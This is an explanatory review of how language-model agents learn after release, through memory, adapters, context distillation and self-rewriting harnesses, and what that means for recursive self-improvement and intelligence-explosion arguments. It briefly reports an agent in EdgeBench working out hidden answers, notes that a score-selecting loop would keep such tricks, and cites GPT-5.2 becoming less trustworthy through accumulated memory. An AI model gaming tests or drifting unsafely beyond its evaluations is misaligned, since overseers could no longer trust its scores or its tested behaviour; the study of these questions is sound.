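The limit is much harder to locate in a large language model. Its training covers an enormous range of tasks, so it is hard to say what would be substantially new to it, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge. The limit also depends on the network. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved that at least one powerful network can approximate any function in a broad class, given the right prompt. They also proved that a given single layer cannot memorize some datasets, however long the prompt.

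The limit is looser for a system that can call the model many times and save the results. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used a Google model with fixed weights to simulate a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program if it has enough time and memory. The machine has 15 states and reads one of two symbols at each step. Schuurmans wrote a prompt for each state. Ordinary software fetched the current prompt from memory, the model output what to write and where to move, and the software saved the result. There are at most 30 combinations of state and symbol, so Schuurmans could check the model's response to each.

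A frozen model with a large enough memory can in principle run any algorithm, including one that trains another network. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) notes that this result is weaker because outside software must pass text between the model and the memory. MILES already does a little of this kind of training, using small networks outside the language model.

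Schuurmans wrote the prompts by hand, so the simulation shows that a frozen model can follow a program in its memory, but not that it can discover a useful one from experience, which is much harder. In practice, what a frozen model can learn probably depends more on what it can work out and write down than on which programs it could run.

### A learning algorithm inside fixed weights

Fixed weights can contain a procedure for learning. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved this for a very small network in *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement*. The network is given a bandit problem, in which it repeatedly picks one of *K* options and receives a noisy reward each time. The goal is to maximize the total reward. The network's context lists its earlier choices and rewards.

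The network learns to imitate an algorithm that gives each option a score. In the simplest case, the score after *t* rounds is

$$\frac{\alpha}{t}\,\big(\text{total reward from the option} - \lambda \times \text{times chosen}\big)$$

The number α sets how strongly the algorithm responds to rewards, and λ makes it less likely to choose the same option too often. The algorithm then turns the scores into probabilities, with higher scores getting higher probabilities, and makes a fixed fraction of its choices at random.

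For example, suppose after ten rounds the algorithm has chosen option A six times for a total reward of 5, and option B four times for a total of 1. With α = 10 and λ = 0.5, the score is 5 − 3 = 2 for A and 1 − 2 = −1 for B. The algorithm would pick A about 95% of the time, or 86% if it makes a fifth of its choices at random.

The network is a single layer of linear self-attention, a simplified version of the mechanism that language models use to relate parts of a text to each other. The layer multiplies items in its context together and adds the results. The total rewards and the counts are sums of this kind, so the layer can calculate the scores directly from the history.

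Yu and colleagues ran the algorithm on many random bandit problems and trained the layer to match its scores. Their training objective penalizes errors according to how much they would change the algorithm's choices. The proof also assumes that the training problems are varied enough, and include enough random choices, to outweigh the noise in the rewards. Under these conditions, the layer that minimizes the objective chooses each option with exactly the same probability as the algorithm, whatever the history, so it can learn from rewards it has never seen before.

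A real language model has many layers of a more complicated kind, learns mostly from text rather than from records of this algorithm, and can give far more than *K* answers. Yu and colleagues do not claim that a deployed model follows any particular learning algorithm. The proof shows that a network can learn from rewards without changing its weights. It also illustrates the limit of doing so, because the layer can only apply the learning rule it acquired in training.

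Their practical method for language models includes a step that the theory does not cover. The model answers a mathematics problem several times, and each answer earns a reward if it agrees with the majority. The system then adds a summary of one answer to the context, selecting the one that makes the model's next answers most consistent. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 11.1% to 30.1%. Accuracy was 19.3% with selection alone and 5.8% with rewards alone, so the rewards helped only when combined with selection.

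### Apple's comparison of memory and training

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026), a study from Apple, compares learning through context, weights or both in the same model. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, is small and has open weights. It worked on 109 tasks in four environments: 22 software issues in the Python library xarray, 21 file-management tasks in AppWorld, 22 measurement tasks in ScienceWorld and 44 faulty queries to a financial database.

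The procedure for each task was:

1. The agent makes 16 attempts with the same context and weights. Its score is the share that succeed.
2. The system updates the context, the weights or both, using these attempts and the feedback on them.
3. The agent makes at least one more round of 16 attempts at the same task. These provide further experience but do not count toward the score.

As in other streams, any gain has to come from earlier tasks. The researchers ran each environment in five random orders.

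The memory held up to about 76,000 tokens of complete records of past attempts, without summaries. This resembles the full-history systems that did well in Continual Learning Bench. The system kept either the best attempt from every round, even if it had failed, or one successful attempt for each task the agent had solved. When the memory was full, the system either dropped the oldest records or stopped adding new ones. These two choices give four versions.

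The weight updates changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones. The researchers trained it in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the system compares the reward $r_i$ for each attempt with the average for the round:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

If four of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success gets a value of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, the system learns nothing from them. In self-distillation, a copy of the model also receives a successful attempt or feedback on a failed one, and training moves the original model's predictions toward the copy's.

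The table gives average success rates in percent. The last three rows use the same memory, which stores only successes until it is full.

| Method | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Self-distillation | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
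| Best attempt from every round, oldest dropped | 39.4 | 66.9 | 50.3 | 28.5 | 46.3 |
| Successes only | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Successes and self-distillation | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Successes and reinforcement learning | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

The best of the four memory versions raised the mean by 20.6 points, compared with 8.2 for reinforcement learning. The researchers identified it after seeing the results, but even the weakest version reached 43.5%, well above reinforcement learning alone. The agent probably lacked information about its environment more than it lacked skill, and records of past attempts supply that information immediately.

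Adding reinforcement learning to the best version of memory raised the mean by another 2.2 points. Across the five orders, the change ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 6.7, so this result is weak on its own. But reinforcement learning also raised the mean with the other three versions, by 1.1 to 6.3 points, and it helped in single runs on two larger sets of tasks. Adding self-distillation raised the mean with two versions and lowered it with the other two.

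Memory and reinforcement learning used the same number of attempts but not the same amount of compute. With memory, the model rereads its records on every attempt, while training requires compute to update the weights. The streams were also short. A memory eventually fills up, so a longer stream might favor training. On the longest stream, the database tasks, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as the best memory.

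### Successes, failures and skipped checks

Storing only successes helped most on AppWorld, where those versions scored about 78%, compared with 63–67% for versions that also kept failures. A successful record gives the agent a complete procedure to copy, while a failed one takes up space and may lead it to repeat a mistake. But the versions that kept failures could store two attempts per task, which left room for fewer different tasks, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

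Failed attempts were more useful on xarray. When the oldest records were dropped from a full memory, the agent solved 39.4% of the issues if the memory included failures and 35.1% if it didn't. The agent seldom solved these issues at first, so a memory of only successes would have filled slowly, and even a failed attempt can show where the relevant code is.

Mirtaheri and colleagues found that an agent with memory explored much less. It almost stopped looking up documentation on AppWorld, searched less code on xarray and surveyed fewer rooms in ScienceWorld. Exploring less saves time when the information has not changed, but the agent also began to skip checks that the current task required.

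This may be why memory helped so little on the database tasks. Knowing how a database is organized does not show whether a query is correct, and the agent increasingly submitted its answer without running a query first. Both correct and wrong submissions became more common. Running a query first would not always have helped. On one task, the grader required the rows in an order that was not mentioned in the instructions. All 16 attempts failed both with memory and without it, although the agent without memory always ran a query first.

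Reinforcement learning restored some of the agent's checking, but the agent still explored less. In one AppWorld task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. In one attempt with memory alone, it requested $31.25 from each of three roommates and submitted its work. In an attempt with memory and reinforcement learning, it calculated the correct share of $29.75 and checked all three requests before submitting. The agent succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts with memory alone and in all 16 with both.

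One likely reason is that reinforcement learning reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including the checks. In self-distillation, the better-informed copy has already seen a solution or feedback and needs to explore less, so the model may learn the copy's shortcuts. Mirtaheri and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. They also did not test whether the extra checks caused the higher success rates, for example by requiring or preventing them.

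They tested what each part of a finished system contributed. On xarray tasks that one agent had already seen, it scored 43.8% with its memory and its adapter, 32.1% with the adapter alone and 23.6% with the memory alone. On AppWorld, the memory alone preserved most of the performance, while the adapter alone did worse than the original model. These agents may have memorized some of the tasks, so the results are better evidence of where each agent stored its experience than of how well it would handle new problems.

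### Other kinds of change

Memory does not always work better than changing the weights, and methods that leave the weights fixed can also lose earlier gains. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, tested eight methods with Qwen3-8B on several kinds of change. In one experiment, the model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, and then biology questions. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to improve it, gained almost 40 points on the financial questions but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage, even though the weights had never changed. A self-distillation method finished at or above its starting score on all three tasks.

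The same self-distillation method did badly when facts changed. Harrington and colleagues used it to train on Wikipedia facts that differed between monthly versions, and the score on facts that had stayed the same fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning updated facts with less damage, but it did poorly at predicting stock movements from company reports, where the rewards were noisy. These experiments used prepared data rather than an agent's own attempts, so they do not contradict the Apple results. They suggest that whether experience is better stored in memory or in the weights depends on whether the system needs to add knowledge or replace it.

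### Training a model to act without its notes

Context distillation trains a model to behave as if the notes in its memory were still in its context. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the notes in its context, while another copy, the student, does not. If a game-playing model moves up 30% of the time without its notes and 80% of the time with them, training pushes the student from 30% toward the teacher's 80%. After enough training, the system can run without the notes.

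The student can learn from text written by the teacher or from its own. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) uses the student's own text, so the student gets corrections in the situations that its own behavior leads to. For a situation *x*, notes *e* and a student response *y*, the training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid e, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

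$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the student's probabilities for the next token differ from the teacher's, and it is zero when they are the same. The formula averages it over every token in the response.

Matching a single response is easier than matching a long series of actions. In principle, the teacher should retry the whole task with its notes, but that requires more interaction with the environment, which may be slow or expensive. The method in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) avoids this by branching off from recorded attempts for one step at a time.

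*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) turns context distillation into a repeating cycle. A deployed model plays games and extracts notes from its records. The developer then trains the notes into the weights and deploys the improved model, which collects new experience. The training needs no correct answers or numerical rewards, because the games return a text description of what happened after each move.

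The researchers tested this on two simple games without telling the models the rules. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a small grid without falling into a hole. The table gives success rates (%) after the first cycle.

| Experience | Sokoban, in context | Sokoban, in weights | Frozen Lake, in context | Frozen Lake, in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
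| None | 7.5 | – | 7.3 | – |
| Complete records | 10.9 | 7.8 | – | – |
| The model's own notes | 18.2 | 21.4 | 23.8 | 31.1 |
| Notes from a larger model | – | – | 18.0 | 22.7 |

After training, the models did better without notes than they had done with notes before training. Training used more games than the notes came from, which may explain part of the gain, so the result does not show that training works better than notes when both draw on the same experience. Notes also helped much more than complete records, the opposite of what several independent tests found. The Sokoban model was small and may have had trouble finding the useful parts of a long record.

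Frozen Lake is a weak test of generalization. The grid has nine squares, and if the start and the goal are in opposite corners, there are only 21 ways to place the two holes. The 128 test maps must then include many repeats, and most of the layouts probably appeared in training.

The method did avoid a common side effect of training, in which the model gets worse at other tasks. Dong and colleagues also measured how well the model followed ordinary instructions unrelated to the games. This ability stayed close to its original level when the student learned from its own responses, but declined when it learned from the teacher's.

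### Memory in small added weights

A system can also train an adapter while working on a task. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory*, built a system called TMEM that does this whenever its context fills up. The model writes questions and answers about what it has just read, and the system trains the adapter on them and then clears the context.

The adapter changes a table of weights *W* into

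$$W' = W + BA$$

where *B* and *A* are much smaller tables. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. TMEM would keep *A* fixed and train only *B*, which would have 4,096 rows and six columns, or 24,576 numbers. An update is therefore quick, and deleting the adapter restores the original model.

TMEM's clearest gains were on questions about long chat histories. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 41.9 out of 100 on LongMemEval-S, compared with 31.7 for a memory of written summaries and 29.0 for one that retrieves notes. On tasks that required searching for the answers to four questions, it led the best text memory by only one point. The form of the training text greatly affected its scores. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, TMEM scored 41.2 on LongMemEval-S when it trained on questions and answers, but 10.4 when it trained on the raw conversation.

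These tests mostly measure whether a model can recall what it has read. They provide little evidence that an adapter helps it solve new problems.

### Facts that a model can repeat but not use

A model may repeat a fact from its weights without being able to use it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained small Qwen3 models on 20 invented facts, one at a time. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. A model that has learned this should be able to work out that a Zorvathine container would melt if filled with liquid nitrogen.

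Some models were trained on only one statement of each fact in two formats, and others on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. After training on a single fact, models in the first group often just repeated the fact when a question required them to apply it. Counting such answers as correct raised their scores by 26 to 28 points, compared with three or four points for models trained on varied examples.

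The difference was larger after all 20 facts. Models trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts, compared with 46% for models trained on varied examples. Context distillation reached 13% when the student learned from the teacher's answers and 27–31% when it learned from its own. The original model scored 91% with the relevant fact in its prompt, although this figure also counts answers that stated the fact without applying it.

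Forgetting depended mainly on how the model learned later facts. In another test, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more. When the later training used repeated statements, the model answered 8–9% of questions about the first fact, however it had learned that fact. When the later training used varied examples, it answered 44–48%.

A model that fails every question about a fact may still retain traces of it. O'Neill and colleagues measured the likelihood that models assigned to a plain statement of each fact. For facts that models had learned from repeated statements but could no longer use at all, a median of 69% of the increase in likelihood from training remained.

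## What follows for arguments about self-improving AI

Some forecasts of very rapid AI progress assume that an AI system will improve itself, use its new abilities to improve itself again, and continue until it far surpasses people. Experiments on memory support the first step, because they show that a system can get better at some tasks even though its weights don't change. They provide little evidence for the later steps, in which each improvement makes the next one easier.

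### The argument in premises

The statistician I. J. Good made the argument in 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good predicted that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument as numbered premises about AI that is more intelligent than any human. Applied to a system that improves itself, it runs roughly as follows:

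1. The system can improve its own abilities.
2. The improved system is better at making further improvements.
3. The gains from successive improvements do not shrink too fast.
4. Therefore, unless something intervenes, the system will end up far more capable than it was at the start.

A disaster or a decision to stop the research, for example, could intervene. Chalmers thinks the most crucial assumption is his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if returns diminish, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers.

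Chalmers shows that the argument needs only an ability that helps a system create systems with more of that ability, and a link between it and the abilities people care about. It does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. Programming is a candidate for such an ability, but answering bank customers is not, because getting better at it does not make an agent better at building agents.

Even accelerating growth in such an ability might not transform the world. *Against the singularity hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into a specified quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a separate claim that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

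Most of the successful memory experiments support only the claim that a system can improve its own abilities. In ArcMemo, for example, self-improvement means solving more puzzles. To find out whether an improved system is also better at improving, researchers would have to measure how fast it learns. They could give an unfamiliar kind of task to two copies of a model, one with a large memory and one with an empty one, and compare how much each gains from the same amount of new experience. None of the memory experiments described so far made this comparison. A large memory could help a model learn faster if it contained advice on how to learn, such as which experiments to try or what makes a note useful, but most stored notes are about the tasks themselves.

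### A simple model of repeated gains

Suppose each cycle of self-improvement adds *r* times as much as the cycle before it. If the first cycle adds *g*, the total gain after *n* cycles is

$$G_n = g\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = g\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

where the last expression applies unless *r* is exactly 1. When *r* is below 1, $r^n$ approaches zero and the total approaches $g/(1-r)$. With a first gain of 5 points and *r* = 0.6, the gains are 5, 3, 1.8, 1.08 and so on, and the total approaches 5/0.4 = 12.5 points, however many cycles follow. When *r* is 1 or more, the gains do not die away.

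| Cycles | Total gain, r = 0.6 | Total gain, r = 1 | Total gain, r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 15.0 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 25.0 | 37.2 |
| 10 | 12.4 | 50.0 | 129.8 |

Chalmers gives an example with *r* = 0.5, in which a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If those increases compound, the system keeps improving forever but never becomes more than about 21% more intelligent than it was at the start.

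A rising score is not enough to estimate *r*, because the score rises in all three columns. Estimating *r* takes at least two successive gains, and the estimate is very sensitive to noise. Suppose a system takes the same test before the first cycle and after each of two cycles, and each score has an independent standard error of two points. If the true first gain is 5 points, the second would be 3 points if *r* were 0.6 and 5 points if *r* were 1. But the difference between the two measured gains has a standard error of about 4.9 points, partly because an error in the middle score shifts the two gains in opposite directions. An experiment of that size could not distinguish gains that are shrinking towards zero from gains that will continue.

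The value of *r* also depends on the scale. A system that scores 60%, 80%, 90% and then 95% gains 20, 10 and 5 points, so *r* is 0.5. But it also removes half of its remaining errors in every cycle, so its progress looks steady on that scale. On any test with a maximum score, the gains in points must eventually shrink, even if the underlying ability is growing faster and faster. Chalmers similarly points out that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some other, such as a logarithmic one, so the scale has to match what people ordinarily mean by far greater intelligence.

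Cost matters as much as the size of the gains. Suppose each cycle adds 5 points but costs twice as much as the one before. The first five cycles would add 25 points, and the next five would add another 25 but cost 32 times as much as the first five. Memory can also raise costs, as it did in the full-history experiments.

Cycles can also get faster. Chalmers cites an argument from the 1990s in which AI systems design computer chips. They double their own speed after two years, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Without physical limits, all the doublings would fit into four years. However, a process with *r* = 0.6 would still approach 12.5 points if its cycles got faster, but sooner.

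### Why memory might matter

*Position: Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs*, by Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Pennsylvania State University and Amazon, makes a strong case for learning after release. It argues that training cannot prepare a model for everything it will meet in use, and that thinking longer about each problem is wasteful when the same problem recurs. For example, it argues that an agent that repeatedly fails to read a new file format should write a program for that format once and reuse it.

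In the Apple comparison, records of past attempts helped from the next task onward. An agent doing research could likewise use the result of a morning's experiment that afternoon, without waiting for a training run.

Memory is also easy to copy. A company can give the same files to a thousand agents overnight, but a person who has learned a job can't teach a thousand colleagues that quickly. If writing and checking a program takes 10,000 tokens and each use saves 500, it takes 20 uses to save as many tokens as were spent. A single agent might take months to reach that number, while a thousand agents could reach it in an hour. Copying spreads mistakes just as quickly, so the quality of the checks matters more when many agents share a memory.

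The experiments may also be too short to show what memory can do. Most of the streams contained at most a few hundred problems, while a widely used agent could attempt millions. Lin and colleagues hypothesize that a system's capacity to adapt grows with the compute it spends on adapting. In their design, a separate agent diagnoses a failure, then plans, makes and tests a change before saving it. They also argue that the usual approach of appending and retrieving notes has diminishing returns because the memory fills up with unverified text. They therefore think that more experience will not be enough without a better process for updating memory.

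A developer can train the memory's contents into a successor's weights, as in the context-distillation experiments. The successor then starts collecting experience with an empty memory and better weights.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

An agent that can edit its own harness can change how it works as well as what it remembers. For example, it can give itself new tools or more tries at a task.

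In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues tested a system of this kind. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for a real AI agent, so the new system tries each change and measures the result.

It starts with one simple coding agent, built around a frozen model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then repeats this cycle:

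1. It picks an agent from an archive of all the working agents so far. High-scoring agents have a better chance, and so do those with few descendants, but any agent in the archive can be picked.
2. The agent examines records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The agent edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

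The system is designed to keep weaker agents. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

After 80 cycles, the score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. Some changes gave the agent better tools, such as an editor that could replace a few words without rewriting the whole file. Others made the agent attempt a task several times and had a model choose the best result, so part of the improvement may have come from extra tries.

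The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14% on both, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench score of 50.0% comes from 200 tasks that also helped guide the search, and there is no result for the full SWE-bench benchmark.

Other tests show that much of the improvement was general:

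| Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The system made its changes with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 40-point gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows that a stronger model can benefit from a harness that a weaker one wrote. The gain that transferred from Polyglot to SWE-bench was much smaller, at 4.5 points.

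In the comparison most relevant to the self-improvement argument, the original agent wrote every change, so better agents could not use their new abilities to improve their successors. Scores rose early but soon leveled off, while the full system continued to improve. Unlike the memory experiments, this comparison provides direct evidence that an improved system can be better at making further improvements.

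The experiment does not show that the gains would continue indefinitely. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and was expensive, and Jenny Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains. They also acknowledge that the underlying model limits the system. People designed the archive and the rule for choosing parents, and the agents could not change either. The experiment also assumes that an agent with a higher score on programming tasks is better at modifying itself. This is reasonable, since modifying itself is a programming task, but an agent could improve at one without improving at the other.

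Later systems address some of these limits. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole family line is, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that the Hyperagents system can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and has improved in several domains. These designs come closer to what Good described, although a loop that can change more of itself may still have diminishing returns.

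Better models have improved scores more than this loop did. In the tests by Song and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 81.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without memory. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the task sets and harnesses differed.

### Ceilings and narrow transfer

Fixed weights limit what a model can learn from its memory, though Schuurmans's simulation suggests the limit is very high in theory. The EdgeBench curve also has a ceiling for each model.

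People who expect memory to matter can reply that developers don't have to keep the same weights forever. Chalmers discusses a similar case. Beyond a certain point, copying a human brain in software more accurately would not make the copy more intelligent, but many fast copies might help researchers find a method that can go further. Language model agents that learn from memory could similarly help develop better training methods. This is a plausible route to rapid progress, but it would not be evidence that models with fixed weights can improve without limit, because the later gains would come from new weights.

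Narrow transfer is a more serious problem. In *Continual-ARC*, even the best memory helped far less on new puzzles than on familiar ones. A self-improving system needs to solve new problems, which will probably get harder as it uses up the easy ideas.

Still, broad transfer may be less important for AI research than for other work. Making a training method more efficient is one long problem, and an agent can spend weeks on it while keeping its code, its results and its notes on failed ideas. Frozen models improve most reliably on this kind of task. An agent that learned nothing about medicine or law could contribute to the next model. But its experience might become less useful once that model arrives, because many of its notes would be about the old one.

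### Outside feedback and stronger models

Many of the larger gains from memory depended on information that the system could not have produced on its own, such as the corrections in the banking experiment and the human solutions behind ArcMemo's seed notes. A system that needs someone to supply the answers is learning, but it is hard to call this self-improvement in the sense that Good's argument requires.

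Yang and colleagues' definition of self-improvement partly answers this objection. It requires autonomy, meaning the process runs without continuing human correction, and continuity, meaning each round builds on the last. A system may use separate programs or models to check its work, as long as the whole loop is automatic. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits this definition during a run, because software tests provide the scores.

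Automatic tests still limit what the system can learn, because people write them and the system improves only at what the tests measure. A loop that selects for high scores would keep and build on a trick like the one in *EdgeBench*, where an agent worked out the hidden answers. Feedback from the world, such as the measured speed of a program or the accuracy of a prediction, is harder to exploit, but it can be slow or expensive to collect. The availability of reliable feedback therefore seems to limit self-improvement more than the size of the memory does.

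The evidence that gains shrink with stronger models is less conclusive. ReasoningBank helped recent models very little in independent tests, probably in part because they had already learned much of what its notes contained. If notes help each new model less, memory will not keep adding to progress. But gains also shrink partly because a strong model has few errors left to remove. Hippo's seven-point gain with GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Verified removed more than a third of the model's remaining errors. In Epoch AI's board game, newer models benefited more from practice than older ones. Gains seem to shrink when notes repeat what a stronger model has already learned, and they can grow when the task contains something that no model could have learned beforehand.

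### Evidence from AI laboratories

AI companies already use their models to help develop new ones, and their experience is more direct evidence about self-improvement than any benchmark. But they are changing the models' weights as well as the software around the models, so faster progress would not show that memory caused it.

Google DeepMind's position appears to have changed within two months. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved. Decrypt reported that month that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published on November 29, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a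 major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In that article, the term covers AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors.

The two statements are compatible. AI could be doing a large share of the work while overall progress continues at its old rate, for example because each advance requires more work than the last. AI might also speed up some steps while others, such as large training runs, take as long as before. Kavukcuoglu also uses "recursive self-improvement" much more broadly than Good's argument requires, to include any help a model gives the people building the next one. The October finding concerns the outcome that matters for the argument, and it is more specific than a remark in an interview.

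METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

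The size of the effect is uncertain. Depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company would reach it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and when automation is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has probably crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive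 extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Whether the speedup compounds depends on the size of *r*. Suppose a step of progress that used to take 12 months now takes six. If the pace stays at that level, each further step also takes six months, and progress is fast but steady. If the pace doubles again with each step, the steps take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and all of them fit within a year. One measurement of a doubled pace is consistent with both scenarios. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This is a reason to take the faster scenario seriously, although a bottleneck may not be visible until a company reaches it.

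The laboratory evidence includes little about memory in particular. Engineers at these companies probably use agents that keep notes and files, but none of these accounts separates the effect of the notes and files from that of better models. A useful study would give research teams the same model with and without its accumulated memory and compare how much the teams achieve.

### The debate over continual learning

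People disagree about how much AI is held back by its limited capacity for continual learning, or learning on the job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025, in "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner", that this was a major obstacle. He thinks human employees are useful largely because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they work. He compared prompting a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and leaving written instructions for the next, a method by which nobody would learn to play, however good the instructions were.

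The memory experiments suggest that this comparison is too pessimistic for some kinds of work. Written instructions are enough to tell a frozen model where a company keeps its sales data or which button submits a form, and the model can use them immediately. The comparison fits better when the skill is hard to put into words, and it also fits the independent tests in which the notes lost information that complete records preserved.

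Lin and colleagues share the concern but conclude instead that the solution is better methods for updating a system after release. They expect any system that stays fixed to degrade or fail during prolonged use, because the world around it changes. A developer could instead replace the model every few months, but this would only provide newer general knowledge. It would not teach the model about one customer's database or one team's habits.

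By November 2026, Patel's timeline had shortened considerably. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. In a debate Patel published on November 27, the researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious, giving about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

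These forecasts cover much more than memory, so they cannot settle how important continual learning is. But progress in mathematics is relevant, because a proof can be checked, most of the background is in published papers, and an agent can keep all its work on one problem. Success there shows how far AI can go when it needs little experience of a particular workplace. The main point of disagreement is probably whether AI research resembles mathematics in this respect. Some parts do, such as making a program run faster, but others, such as choosing which expensive experiment to run, depend on judgment that researchers build up over years and seldom write down.

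Continual learning could also be a real obstacle without delaying self-improvement for long. AI systems that are good at research but poor at learning on the job could still help invent better ways of learning. The obstacle would then matter more for ordinary jobs than for the research needed to overcome it.

### Testing a system that keeps learning

Companies usually test a model for dangerous abilities and unsafe behavior before they release it. These tests cover the original weights with the original memory, which is often empty. If the system accumulates memory after release, the results may no longer describe it. Six months later, its stored tools, notes and instructions may be very different even if its weights are identical.

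The change may affect what the system can do. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored less than a third as high with the original agent as with the evolved one, although the weights were the same. Testing it with only the original agent would therefore have underestimated what it could do. Companies often test models with better harnesses than the original agent, which reduces the problem, but they cannot test with tools that an agent has not yet written.

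Accumulated memory can also affect a model's safety. In the TAME experiment, GPT-5.2 became less trustworthy after accumulating memory from harmless tool-use tasks. Jenny Zhang and colleagues warn that a self-improving loop could worsen such problems over successive generations if its benchmark does not measure safety. They ran their own agents in isolated environments with time limits, recorded every change, and found no sign of harmful behavior.

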